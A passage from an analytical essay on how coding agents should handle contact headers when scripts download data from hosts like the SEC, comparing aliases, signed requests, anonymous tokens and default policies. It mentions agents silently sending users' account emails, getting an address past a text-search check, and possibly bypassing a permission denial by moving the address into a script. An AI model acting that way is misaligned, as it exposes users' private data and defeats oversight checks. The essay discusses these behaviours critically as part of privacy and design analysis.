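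The developers' own rules support the objection. OpenAI accepts implicit agreement, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to ask needless questions. An agent would be much less useful if it could do only what the user had spelled out. The agent also makes many other choices for Jane, such as which files to download and which compression formats to accept, and she would be irritated if it asked her about them.

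But implied agreement covers only what a person would expect. Everyone knows that an airline needs a passenger's name, whereas Jane can open the same filings in her browser without giving an email address, so she has no reason to suspect that a script will send one. The users who found their addresses in Claude Code's transcripts were evidently surprised. They are a biased sample, because people who didn't mind had little reason to complain, but the disclosure clearly wasn't obvious to everyone.

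Giving out her private address isn't an ordinary condition of the task either. Nearly all hosts that ask for a contact would accept a role address or a web page. The objection may show that Jane has agreed to meet the SEC's requirement somehow, but not that she has agreed to do so by giving her private address, which is the most revealing option available.

Where the agent gets the information also matters. The travel agent uses the name and passport details that Jane gave him for the booking. If he needed a second contact number and took one from a letter on her desk, she could fairly object, even though the airline had asked for it. The account email is like the number in the letter, because she provided it for a different purpose, to sign in to Claude Code.

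The objection holds in some cases, such as a registration for Frost. If Jane has configured a contact for edgartools and asks the agent to use that library, she has already decided what the SEC should receive. A developer whose project instructions specify a User-Agent for every script has also decided in advance. Asking these users again would only waste their time.

Expectations could also change. If most people knew that scripts identify their users, asking for a script would imply more than it does today. Researchers could measure expectations by showing users of coding agents a task and asking what they think the website will receive, then showing them the actual command and asking whether they would have approved it. The questions would need to cover sensitive tasks as well as dull ones, because a large majority might approve an identifying header on a request for Amazon's revenue while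 the journalist looking into the city's payments would still have good reason to refuse one.

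## Can a host hold an automated client to account without learning who the user is?

A host can use a contact address to reach someone who can fix a faulty program, and to tell apart clients that run the same software. The address may also deter abuse, since people tend to behave better when others can reach them with complaints. An ordinary email address works well for reporting faults if its owner reads it, but poorly for telling clients apart or deterring abuse, because anyone can open a new mailbox in a minute.

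None of these jobs requires Jane's name. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that services want to identify agents for very different reasons, from settling who is liable for a bad purchase to managing their own capacity. For some of those purposes, they may not need to identify the agent at all.

### Contacts that don't name the user

The simplest substitute is a web page for the project, such as a public code repository where anyone can report a problem. Staff can reach Jane there only if she checks the page or gets notifications from it. A repository can also reveal more than an email address. If Jane keeps it under her usual account, visitors can see her other projects and perhaps the email addresses in her commits.

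A role address works best for a company, where a colleague can answer while the person who started the script is on holiday. Jane could open a separate mailbox for her scripts, but only she would read it, and she would have to remember to check it.

A forwarding alias is usually better for one person. Apple, Mozilla and others run services that create a new address and forward its mail to the user's real one. The SEC could write to Jane without learning her private address, and she could turn the alias off if it attracted spam. If she used a different alias for each host, two hosts couldn't match their logs by email address. A court could probably still get her name from the company that runs the alias, because the company knows who she is. Adding a tag to her normal address, as in "jane.doe+sec@example.com", offers much less protection, because anyone can delete the tag.

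The agent's developer could also run the address. Jane's script might give "job-7k2m@contact.agent.example", and the developer would record which session used it and show her any message that arrived. Jane wouldn't have to set anything up, but the developer would have to deal with complaints about scripts on machines it can't control. It would also need to screen the messages, since a stranger who found the address in a leaked log could email asking for an API key, and an agent might read the message before Jane did. The support link in WebFetch's header is a crude version of this, but Anthropic can't tell from that header which user a complaint is about.

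| Contact | Who has to answer | Which hosts' rules seem to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Project page or repository | Jane, if she checks it | MET Norway, MusicBrainz and Wikimedia; probably the BLS. Crossref needs an email address, and the SEC asks for one |
| Role address | Whoever reads the mailbox | All of the above, including Crossref and the SEC |
| Forwarding alias | Jane, in her normal inbox | The same hosts as a role address, and presumably Frost |
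| Address run by the agent's developer | The developer first, then Jane | Probably the same hosts as a role address, if complaints really reach the person running the script |

MET Norway bans random strings in the User-Agent, and many aliases look random, so using an alias there carries a small risk. Jane would be safer with one that reads like a project name.

Crossref counts requests by email address. If the developer ran a single address for the agent, all its users would share one limit. If the developer created a new address for every job, a heavy user could escape the limit by starting more jobs. The developer would have to give each user a fixed address, which creates a new privacy problem.

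### A code can track someone without naming them

According to a report from August 2026, an agent called Grok Bot sent a User-Agent header containing a stable code derived from the user's account. The claim deserves some caution, since recorded requests or the developer's own documentation would be better evidence.

Suppose Jane's agent sent "user-83f1c0" to every website. A job board, a clinic and the SEC would each see the code without her name. If any two of them compared logs, they would find that the same person had visited both. A company that carries traffic for many websites could see this in its own logs. If Jane then had the agent order a book, the shop could attach her name and street address to the code. Anyone who got that information could put her name on the older visits. She can delete a cookie, but she would probably need a new account to get rid of the code.

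Making the code by hashing an email address doesn't solve this. A hash function always turns the same text into the same fixed-length string, so anyone with a long list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

A developer could do better by mixing in a secret key, the host's name and the month:

```
code = keyed_hash(secret, account + host + month)
```

The SEC would then see one code for Jane in October and another in November, and MET Norway would see different ones, so the two hosts couldn't match their codes. The SEC could limit a single code or report it to the developer, who could work out whose it was. But each host could still link Jane's visits within a month, and a single revealing request could connect her name to all of them.

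Flanagan worries about this kind of linking. An agent's requests can reveal what someone is trying to achieve as well as which sites they visit. Her example is a person who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, to get to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. She writes that identifying software as an agent needn't identify its user, but that the information services exchange to trust the agent could make the user identifiable.

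Cloudflare sells a tool that also relies on codes for individual users. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets a website act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains that the company generates these codes on its own network, so the agent doesn't send one to every site it visits, as Grok Bot reportedly did. The tool is meant to counter account abuse, and Jane has no account at EDGAR.

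### How Web Bot Auth works

The Web Bot Auth protocol identifies the service behind a client without identifying the user. It addresses a weakness of User-Agent headers, which anyone can copy. IP addresses are a poor alternative because many services rent theirs from cloud companies that also rent to others.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version, which works like this:

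1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its website.
2. For each request, the client lists the parts it is going to sign, which must include the name of the host or the full address of the page. It adds a start and an expiry time and signs all this with the private key.
3. The host reads the operator's web address in the request and downloads the public key from there. It can store the key for later requests.
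4. The host uses the public key to check that the signature matches and hasn't expired.

A signed request for Amazon's figures could look like this, with an invented operator and shortened codes:

```
GET /api/xbrl/companyfacts/CIK0001018724.json HTTP/1.1
Host: data.sec.gov
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1792028832;expires=1792028892;
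  keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

"@authority" stands for the host's name, here data.sec.gov. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and this signature is valid for one minute. The signature doesn't cover the name of the file, so anyone who obtained it could use it to request other files from the same server until it expired. The client can prevent this by signing the path as well.

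If the check succeeds, the SEC knows that somebody with a key published at agent.example signed the request. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want hosts to recognise them, and they note that a valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or has permission for what it is doing. An operator can also abandon one web address and start again with another.

Web Bot Auth therefore lets hosts tell services apart, and it deters misbehaviour by services that have a reputation to lose. The signature doesn't include a contact, but a companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which an operator publishes its identity, its purpose and the request rates to expect. A developer could put its complaints address in that file once, so the agent wouldn't have to write a contact into each header.

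The protocol is still a draft. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, traces it from Cloudflare's proposal of May 2025 to 1 September 2026, when an IETF working group adopted the draft. Companies already use it. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents in the cloud both sign their requests. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, calls this experimental, and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as their main method.

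### Why it doesn't suit an agent on a laptop

In Web Bot Auth, the operator holds the private key, which is simple when the agent runs on the operator's servers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category for agents that work for individual people, in which the company hosting the agent or its remote browser signs the requests. But Jane's script runs on her own machine, and each of the three ways to sign its requests has problems.

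Anthropic could include its private key in Claude Code. But then anyone could extract the key from the program and sign requests as Anthropic.

Anthropic could instead keep the key on its servers and sign the requests that Jane's laptop sends. If the signature covered only the host's name, Anthropic wouldn't have to learn which file she wanted. But it would be vouching for a request it hadn't seen, from a script she could have edited. The script would also have to fetch a signature and add it to each request, which curl doesn't do by itself.

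Jane could instead have her own key. She would need a website to publish it on, and every host that saw the key could use it to recognise her. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person exposes personal information and can be used to track that person. They prefer keys that stand for a role, a company or a program. They also write that the protocol is unsuitable for anyone who doesn't want their agent to identify itself.

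So most requests from scripts like Jane's will probably stay unsigned. Under the draft, hosts should not infer anything from a missing signature, because it doesn't show that the sender is a program or that it is hiding something. Hosts can still treat unsigned requests however they like. Some agents will also look exactly like their users. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that a service may see an ordinary logged-in customer when software is doing the clicking.

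Even in the cloud, an operator's signature covers too many people to identify one user. If one user of an agent overloads a host, the host can limit the whole service, which punishes everyone else, or ask the operator to find the user responsible. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) criticises agents for hiding their users from websites. According to Rijo, the company wants websites to be able to recognise users, serve them and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly, and it has announced a coalition to take this proposal to standards bodies.

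Someone who opens Amazon's public filings in a browser gives the SEC an IP address but no name or email. If an agent should leave the relationship between user and site as it was, the SEC has no claim to more than that from Jane's agent. Cloudflare's argument is mainly about agents that don't run on the user's device, and it is stronger for purchases and logged-in accounts, where the site would normally know its customer.

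### How to limit a client without naming it

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) says that using Web Bot Auth to identify individual users would be an unacceptable privacy risk. It proposes a different method, based on a protocol called Privacy Pass. The client gets a limited number of tokens and uses one for each request. The host can check that a token is genuine and unused, but can't tell whose it is.

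Three parties are involved besides the client. An attester confirms that the client belongs to a real account and decides how many tokens it may have. For a coding agent, the attester could be the developer. An issuer signs the tokens, and the host accepts them.

The issuer signs a token without seeing it. One way to do this uses RSA, a common signature method, which can be illustrated with small numbers. All the calculations below are modulo 33, so only the remainder after dividing by 33 counts. The issuer's public key is 3 and its private key is 7.

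1. Jane's client makes up a random serial number and hashes it. Say the result is 5.
2. The client picks a secret blinding number, 8, and computes 5 × 8³, which is 19. It sends 19 to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs 19 by raising it to the power of its private key. 19⁷ is 13, and it sends that back.
4. The client removes the blinding by dividing 13 by 8. The answer is 14, because 14 × 8 is 112, which leaves 13. This is exactly the signature the issuer would have given for 5.
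5. When the client makes a request, it shows the host the serial number and the signature, 14. The host computes 14³, gets 5, and sees that this matches the hash. It also checks that nobody has used the serial number before.

The issuer saw 19 and 13, while the host sees a serial number and 14. Even if the two share their records, they can't match one pair to the other without the blinding number, which never left Jane's laptop. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

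Suppose the SEC required one token per request and each account got 100 tokens an hour. If Jane's script got stuck in a loop, the SEC would stop serving it when the tokens ran out. Someone who wanted 100,000 requests an hour would need 1,000 accounts. The limit would still apply to a client that switched IP addresses, as Crossref's does, but the SEC wouldn't receive an email address or anything else that stayed the same across requests.

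These basic tokens have drawbacks. Each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, or 500 kilobytes for 1,000 requests. A client can't safely use the same token at two hosts, because the hosts could recognise it. And once a client has its tokens, the host can't cancel them, even if it notices an attack.

Two newer designs under discussion at the IETF deal with some of this:

- **Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC)** give the client one credential, from which it can make a fixed number of tokens for each host. It can use several at once, which suits a script that downloads files in parallel.
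- **Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT)** contain a hidden counter. The host lowers it after a request and returns a fresh credential with the new balance. The client proves that it has credit left without showing how much, because a host that could see the number could set it to an unusual value and recognise the client next time. A host can also refuse to return a credential, which stops a client that misbehaves.

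Neither design gives the host anyone to write to. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft based on ARC, acknowledges that hosts can't use it to keep lists of allowed and blocked clients or to audit what a bot has done. How much that matters depends on why the host wanted a contact. If the aim was to protect the server, a hard limit works better than an email that Jane won't read until the evening. If staff want to tell her that her script has been downloading an outdated file for months, an email alias would be more useful than tokens because it lets them reach her.

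Tokens also don't hide Jane's IP address, so the SEC can still use it to link her visits. The promise that nobody can connect two tokens holds fully only if she also uses a VPN or something similar.

### Who decides which clients get credentials?

With anonymous credentials, a host has to trust the issuer and the attester instead of the user. If hosts accepted tokens only from a few large companies, those companies could decide who gets to choose their own software for using the web. Jane might have to pay for a particular agent to download public data that she can now get with a free command-line tool.

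Apple has used Privacy Pass tokens since 2022 to let its customers skip CAPTCHAs (Mozilla, 2026). The tokens keep customers' visits private, but only people with Apple-approved hardware and software can get them. Google proposed going further by letting websites check which browser and operating system a visitor was using, but it dropped the proposal in 2023.

Mozilla's answer is a design called PACT, which it began working out with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026. Any website could vouch for users who have something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or an account in good standing. Each host would choose which websites to trust. When a client presented its proof, the host would learn that one of those websites had vouched for it, but not which one, because the name could reveal something private about the user, for example if the website belonged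 to a clinic or a political group.

An agent could use its user's credentials, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Or the agent's developer could vouch for it. A visitor with no credentials would fall back on today's methods, such as solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account, though a CAPTCHA is little help when a script runs at night with nobody there to solve it.

The reply is only partly convincing, because hiding who vouched for a client gives hosts a new reason to favour well-known organisations. A host can't give clients from a strict organisation better initial access than clients from a lax one, since the difference would reveal who vouched for them. It has to start every client at the level that suits the weakest organisation on its list, and the easiest way to raise that level is to drop small and unfamiliar organisations. Mozilla recognises this danger and suggests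 calculating a score for each organisation from encrypted reports, so that hosts could judge newcomers fairly. It also admits that its design can't reverse existing concentration, and much of the system still needs to be worked out.

Cloudflare's test for such systems, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), is that anyone in the world must still be able to build their own device or browser and get access to the web. "If that property cannot hold, we should stop." The basic forms of ARC and ACT make this test harder to pass because the host needs the issuer's private key to check a credential, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only on websites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone could check are possible but need more computing power.

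Web Bot Auth has attracted similar criticism. Its rules let anyone with a website publish a key without registering anywhere, but in practice many hosts rely on Cloudflare's list of approved bots and agents. Agent Community objects that operators have to apply for a place on this list and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes them when their traffic drops off. It concedes that this may be sensible quality control for Cloudflare's customers. But Jane's six requests would never meet the minimum, although hosts have the least reason to worry about traffic like hers.

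Hosts benefit from credentials only if they treat clients without them worse. The scrapers that reach OpenStreetMap through 100,000 home connections won't request tokens while anonymous requests still work. But a host that refuses anonymous requests also loses harmless visitors whose software is too old or too simple to use tokens, including most existing scripts. A public agency would find that hard to justify for data that everyone is entitled to read. It could instead keep a low limit for anonymous clients and offer a higher one to clients with a token, much as Crossref does with email addresses.

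MET Norway's and the SEC's published rules currently ask for contact details in the User-Agent, so Jane could satisfy them with an alias, which she could set up today, but not with a token or a signature.

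## Which default should a coding agent follow?

Jane could set up an alias today, but most people who ask a coding agent for data have never thought about contact headers. The agent needs a default for when the user hasn't given instructions about them. The table compares eight possible defaults.

| Default | User's privacy | Honesty to the host | Use to the host | Does the task get done? | Interruptions | If nobody is there to answer |
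|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the account email silently | Poor | The address is real, but its owner doesn't know she is the contact | High, if she reads her email | Nearly always | None | Sends the address |
| Ask each time | Good, while she still reads the questions | Good | High, if she agrees | Yes, if she agrees | Many | Waits or fails |
| Ask once and remember the answer for that host | Good | Good | High, if she agrees | Yes, if she agrees | One per host | Works where she has already agreed |
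| Send only a contact the user has configured | Good | Good | High, if she has configured one | Yes with a contact; without one, only where it is optional | None after setup | Works the same |
| Name the software and no person | Very good | Good | Some: staff can block the program but can't write to anyone | Only where a contact is optional | None | Works the same |
| Give a role or developer address | Good | Good, if whoever answers can reach the person running the script | High for a team's mailbox, low for a distant developer | Usually | None | Works the same |
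| Decline and report that the host requires a contact | Very good | Good | None, but no burden either | No | One report | Stops and leaves the report |
| Invent an address or pose as a browser | Good | Bad | Worse than none, because it misleads staff | Usually, until someone notices | None | Carries on with false details |

An agent that sends a website the user's account email address without telling the user finishes the task without interrupting them. Users immediately notice that the task is done and that they weren't interrupted, which may be why a model trained to complete tasks ends up sending the address.

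Asking each time is less safe than it looks, because the number of questions depends on how the agent happens to work. Jane gets one question if the agent puts six requests into one script, but six if it runs a separate curl command for each, and she will soon approve those by habit.

Remembering her answer solves this only if the agent also remembers refusals. Otherwise, it would ask again on every visit until she gave in. The saved answer should also apply only to a particular kind of job, because agreeing to be the contact for a short search doesn't mean agreeing to be the contact for a nightly download.

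A configured contact and a bare software name work well together because the agent can send the contact where a host requires one and only the software's name everywhere else. Neither interrupts Jane or depends on her being awake. But if she hasn't configured a contact, the agent has none to send to a host that requires one, and most users will start out in that position.

### What libraries, hosts and developers recommend

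Developers of download libraries had to choose a default long before coding agents existed. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) lets programs search its scientific databases and asks them for a name and an email address. The address should be the software developer's and "not that of a third-party end user". If NCBI blocks an IP address for overloading its servers, it restores service only after the developers have registered both.

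In another chapter of the same documentation, NCBI asks for the opposite. It requests the "E-mail address of the E-utility user" (E-utilities is the name of the service). An agent that had read only this chapter would conclude that NCBI wanted Jane's address.

Two free libraries for biologists handle NCBI's request differently. According to BioRuby's *class Bio::NCBI*, the library sends its own staff's email address unless the user sets another. An older version of Biopython sends its own name and leaves the email address empty until the user fills it in.

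Libraries for the SEC's data rely more on the user to supply contact details. sec-edgar-downloader requires programmers to give a company name and an email address when they start it. edgartools reads a name and an email address from two environment variables, EDGAR_NAME and EDGAR_EMAIL. If neither is set, its requests identify only the library.

None of these documented defaults involves searching the user's computer for an address, although the Git configuration would often have supplied one.

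BioRuby's approach would suit a coding agent least, because BioRuby's staff can't stop a script on Jane's laptop, and Anthropic's staff couldn't either. BioRuby's documentation defends the default by saying that NCBI uses the details only to unblock IP addresses, but other hosts want them for more than that. Wikimedia Phabricator records a change to "ban default UAs with forge URLs", which apparently means blocking default User-Agent headers that link to a library's page on a site such as GitHub. Such a link leads to the library's developers, who usually don't know who is running it.

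Some people recommend more disclosure than any of these libraries provide by default. Hearth recommends the From header to other developers and requires it in an API client he uses for several projects, and he says he probably sends it in more places than he needs to. Wandering Thoughts even recommends that scripts name their users.

Hearth's advice suits him because he writes his own scrapers and chose the address himself. A coding agent can't copy his practice unless its user makes that choice too. Wandering Thoughts is one person's site, and its author may set whatever condition he likes, but a user may prefer to go without the page.

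### False addresses and placeholders

Inventing an address or posing as Chrome protects Jane's real address about as well as leaving it out. But both are dishonest because they mislead the host's staff, who may act on the false belief. Staff might write to a stranger about Jane's script, wait for a reply instead of blocking it, or count the script as a human reader.

The IETF's *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110) encourages developers not to use the names of other products in the User-Agent header, because this defeats the header's purpose. If a client poses as another, the host can assume that the user wants responses made for that other client. Jane's script might then receive a page built for Chrome that it can't read.

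A User-Agent header can resemble a browser's without being deceptive. One of the Internet Archive's crawlers starts its header with "Mozilla/5.0", as browsers do, but then gives the name archive.org_bot and a link to a page about it, so anyone who reads the whole line can identify the crawler.

Hosts still use the User-Agent header to identify honest clients, even though hostile clients fake it. In *No user-agent = 403*, corbet (2025), the editor of the Linux news site LWN, described how AI scrapers pretend to be desktop browsers and called the header a "fully attacker-controlled string that really has nothing of value in it". That fairly describes what hostile clients send, but an agent with millions of users could do a lot to make the header useless for identifying honest clients as well.

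A better argument for giving false details is W3C's principle that people may make up what they tell a website. W3C adds that sites should plan for deception. But that freedom belongs to Jane, and it doesn't give the agent a reason to lie when she hasn't asked it to. If she asks for a false address, the agent can suggest a forwarding alias, since W3C lists separate email addresses for each site as one way software can help.

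Placeholders are harder to judge. The table compares four things an agent could put where the SEC expects a contact.

| Text in the header | What a person reading the log would conclude | What a simple automatic check would find |
|---|---|---|
| "no contact given" | There is nobody to write to | No address |
| research@example.com | It is a placeholder, perhaps left in by mistake | A well-formed address |
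| An invented Gmail address | There is a real person to write to, which is false | A well-formed address |
| An alias that forwards to Jane | There is a real person to write to, which is true | A well-formed address |

An obvious placeholder at example.com is less bad than an invented Gmail address, because it wouldn't fool an attentive person and complaints sent to it can't reach a stranger. But it can still pass a check meant to ensure that staff can reach someone. The agent would then have obtained the file by appearing to meet a condition it hadn't met, so it shouldn't use a placeholder at a host that requires a contact. MET Norway might also treat a placeholder as fake identification and ban the client permanently. Writing "No contact given" makes the missing contact clear to staff and to any program that checks for one, and leaves the host free to refuse.

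An agent could easily send a placeholder by accident. The sample request in Public Agent Wiki's *SEC EDGAR API company facts and filings*, an anonymous page written for AI agents, has "MyAgent research@example.com" as its User-Agent. Contact details are mandatory, according to the page, but an agent that copied the sample word for word wouldn't provide any real ones.

### Four jobs

Suppose Jane is waiting while a coding agent finds ten years of Amazon's revenue, which takes six requests to the SEC. Naming only the script might not satisfy the SEC, and Jane has no role address to give. Declining the task would be unhelpful when she is there to answer a question, so the agent should ask her once which contact details it may share.

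The agent can also offer Jane a way to get the data without giving an address. According to the SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a single file contains all the figures a company has reported under standard labels. Jane could open the link in her browser and save the file for the agent to read, so the agent wouldn't have to pose as a browser.

Downloading 100,000 files from the SEC would take at least 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, because the SEC's current maximum is ten requests a second. If the agent silently sent Jane's account email with each request, her address would end up in 100,000 log entries. If the agent splits the job among three subagents, they have to share the limit of ten requests a second.

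Before asking about a contact, the agent should check whether the job needs 100,000 requests. Every night the SEC compiles its structured financial data into one ZIP file, which it calls the most efficient way to fetch large amounts of data. If Jane only wants figures, that one download could replace all of those requests. If she wants the text of the filings, the SEC has an archive for each filing day. Ten years would come to roughly 2,500 archives, but they would include many filings she doesn't need, and the SEC asks people to download only what they need.

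If she does need the separate files, the agent should ask her for a contact before it starts. The script will use somebody else's server for hours, which justifies asking her one question, and she may well leave before it finishes. A team mailbox would be better than her own address here, because a colleague could stop the script while she is out.

If an agent asks a question during a scheduled run at 2 a.m., with nobody present, the job waits until morning. This is one reason Anthropic changed Claude Code's email check to refuse instead of ask. On 6 November, Anthropic had also added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue. The setting works only if the agent accepts the denial and doesn't bypass it, for example by moving the address into a script file.

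The agent should ask Jane which contact details to give when she schedules the job, since she is there to answer. It can save her choice and use it every night. If the host later starts to require something she hasn't agreed to, the job should stop, keep the last good table and leave her a note. She would lose a night's data, which could matter if she has a deadline.

The agent could also schedule the job for later. The SEC republishes its ZIP file at about 3 a.m. Eastern time, so a job that runs at 2 a.m. would always get the previous night's version.

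**A user who has asked for anonymity.** The journalist investigating a city's payments has told the agent not to let the city know who is looking. Sending her account email would break that instruction, and a role address at her newspaper would give away almost as much. A distinctive name for the script would let the city link all her downloads, so the software library's default name may be better if the city accepts it. W3C warns that missing information can be revealing too. If nearly every other client of the city's data portal gives a contact, the one that doesn't will stand out.

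If the portal requires contact details, the agent should tell the user and not use the portal. It can look for the same records elsewhere, but it shouldn't ask her at every new host whether she has changed her mind about sharing her details. It also shouldn't promise that she is anonymous, because each host still receives an IP address.

### Code that other people will run

Jane might ask for a script that her colleagues or strangers will use later. If the agent writes her address into the source code, everyone who gets the code can read it, and every copy will send it. The SEC could end up writing to Jane about a faulty loop on a stranger's computer. Crossref counts requests by email address, so everyone using the script would share her limit.

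The address should be in a setting that each person fills in:

```
import os, sys

contact = os.environ.get("SEC_CONTACT")
if not contact:
    sys.exit("Set SEC_CONTACT to an address where the SEC can "
             "reach the person running this script.")

headers = {"User-Agent": f"revenue-script/1.0 ({contact})"}
```

If the setting is empty, the script prints the reason and stops before it contacts the SEC. For a host where a contact is optional, it could continue and send only its own name. Jane should keep any file that contains her settings out of Git, or she will publish the address anyway.

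The agent can use the same setting for its own requests. If Jane has stored a contact there, the model can write "$SEC_CONTACT" in a curl command and the shell will insert the address, so the model never needs to have it in its context. This resembles the command that got the Git address past a text search, but here Jane has chosen the address for this purpose.

A published program may need a second contact, for its maintainers. MusicBrainz wants to reach whoever can fix the software, as does NCBI in one of its two chapters. That contact is the same for every user, so a project page or role address can safely go in the source code. The IETF's standard uses a role address, spider-admin@example.org, in its example of a From header.

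### An order for the decision

These cases suggest an order in which a coding agent could decide:

1. Check whether the host requires a contact. If it doesn't, name the software honestly, leave out the person and carry on. For a large or repeated job, treat a polite request as a requirement.
2. If the host requires one, check whether it accepts a non-personal contact, and whether the user or her organisation already has one for this purpose. If so, use it.
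3. Otherwise, check whether the user has already decided. She may have configured a contact, or answered the question before for this host and this kind of job. Follow her decision, even if that means going without the data.
4. If she hasn't decided and is there to answer, ask her once, before the first request, and save the answer.
5. If nobody can answer, stop, keep any finished work, and report what the host requires.

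An explicit instruction from the user overrides this order. If she has asked to stay anonymous, for example, the agent can't use a role address that identifies her employer. The agent may never invent a contact, and it may take one from the sign-in details, Git or old files only if she agrees.

The SEC is a borderline case for the opening check because it words its rule as a request but may block scripts that ignore it. The agent should treat the rule as a requirement rather than test how little contact information the SEC will accept. If sharing contact details only brings a benefit, such as Crossref's higher limits, the agent should ask Jane only if that benefit would save her a lot of time.

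For the six requests, the agent's question could read:

> I need a few files from the SEC to find Amazon's revenue, and I haven't contacted the SEC yet. It asks scripts that download company data to include a contact address, and it may block scripts that don't. Its staff could write to that address if the script caused problems, and the address may appear in the SEC's logs next to the files you download. You can type an address for me to use (an alias or a shared mailbox is fine); download the data in your browser from a link I give you, without an address; or have me look in the annual reports on Amazon's website instead. I'll remember your choice for small downloads from the SEC, but I'll check with you again if you ask me to run this on a schedule.

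This message doesn't offer the account email as a ready-made choice. Offering it would save Jane some typing, but she might click on it without considering where the address would go. She can still type it if she wants to.

The timing of the question also matters. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), a draft on software's duties to its users, calls for explanations in terms the user is likely to understand, at times and frequencies that help rather than distract. Before the first request, Jane is still thinking about the task. Ten minutes later, the agent might include the same question in a long command that she has to approve before she can see her table.

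### Would this mean too many questions?

In an invented example, Jane's agent connects to 40 hosts in a month, five of them require contact details, and the agent runs 20 commands against each of those five. If it asked her before each of those commands, it would interrupt her 100 times. If it followed the procedure, it would ask five questions in the first month and fewer later. If she had configured one contact for all hosts that require one, it would not need to ask her at all.

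The procedure does make more work for the agent, which has to find out what each host requires. Reading the terms takes time, and some sites don't publish any. An agent could instead wait for an error, but a host may block a client without sending a useful error message. Developers could give their agents a list of the rules at popular hosts, but they would need to keep it up to date, since several hosts have changed their rules since 2025.

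### Would it let users free-ride on hosts?

A server operator could complain that Jane gets free data and gives nothing back, not even a way to reach her. Serving automated requests does cost money. In a presentation for the IETF, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that its bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

But under this procedure, the agent never deceives a host to get data for Jane. If a host requires a contact and she won't give one, she doesn't get the data. She stays anonymous only for small jobs at hosts that don't require a contact, and those hosts can start requiring one.

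The objection is stronger for hosts that rely on goodwill. They may ask politely because they don't want to turn anyone away, and an agent that ignored every polite request would push them towards stricter rules. The procedure therefore treats such requests as requirements for large or repeated jobs. For small jobs, the agent should instead behave carefully towards the host, for instance by waiting 60 seconds before retrying if Wikimedia's server specifies that delay.

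A host could reasonably want more than this. At Wandering Thoughts, the agent would ask the user or stay away, which may not satisfy an author who hoped visitors would simply comply.

### What about users who would have agreed?

Most people would probably give the SEC an email address if asked. For them, the question wastes a little time, and an unattended job that stops wastes more. A student could fairly complain if her overnight download stopped over a detail she considers trivial.

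A developer could reduce how often the agent interrupts users by asking for contact details when they install it. The setting could be a blank field labelled "Contact for websites that require one", with a short explanation. People who don't mind sharing an address could fill in the field and not be asked again. But they would decide before they knew which websites were involved, so the agent should let them make exceptions and show them where it has used the address.

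The developer shouldn't prefill the contact field with the account email, even if nine in ten users would accept it. Users who don't look at the setting would then send their address without choosing to, including the few who have a serious reason to withhold it. A user who would have agreed but leaves the field blank can still add an address later.
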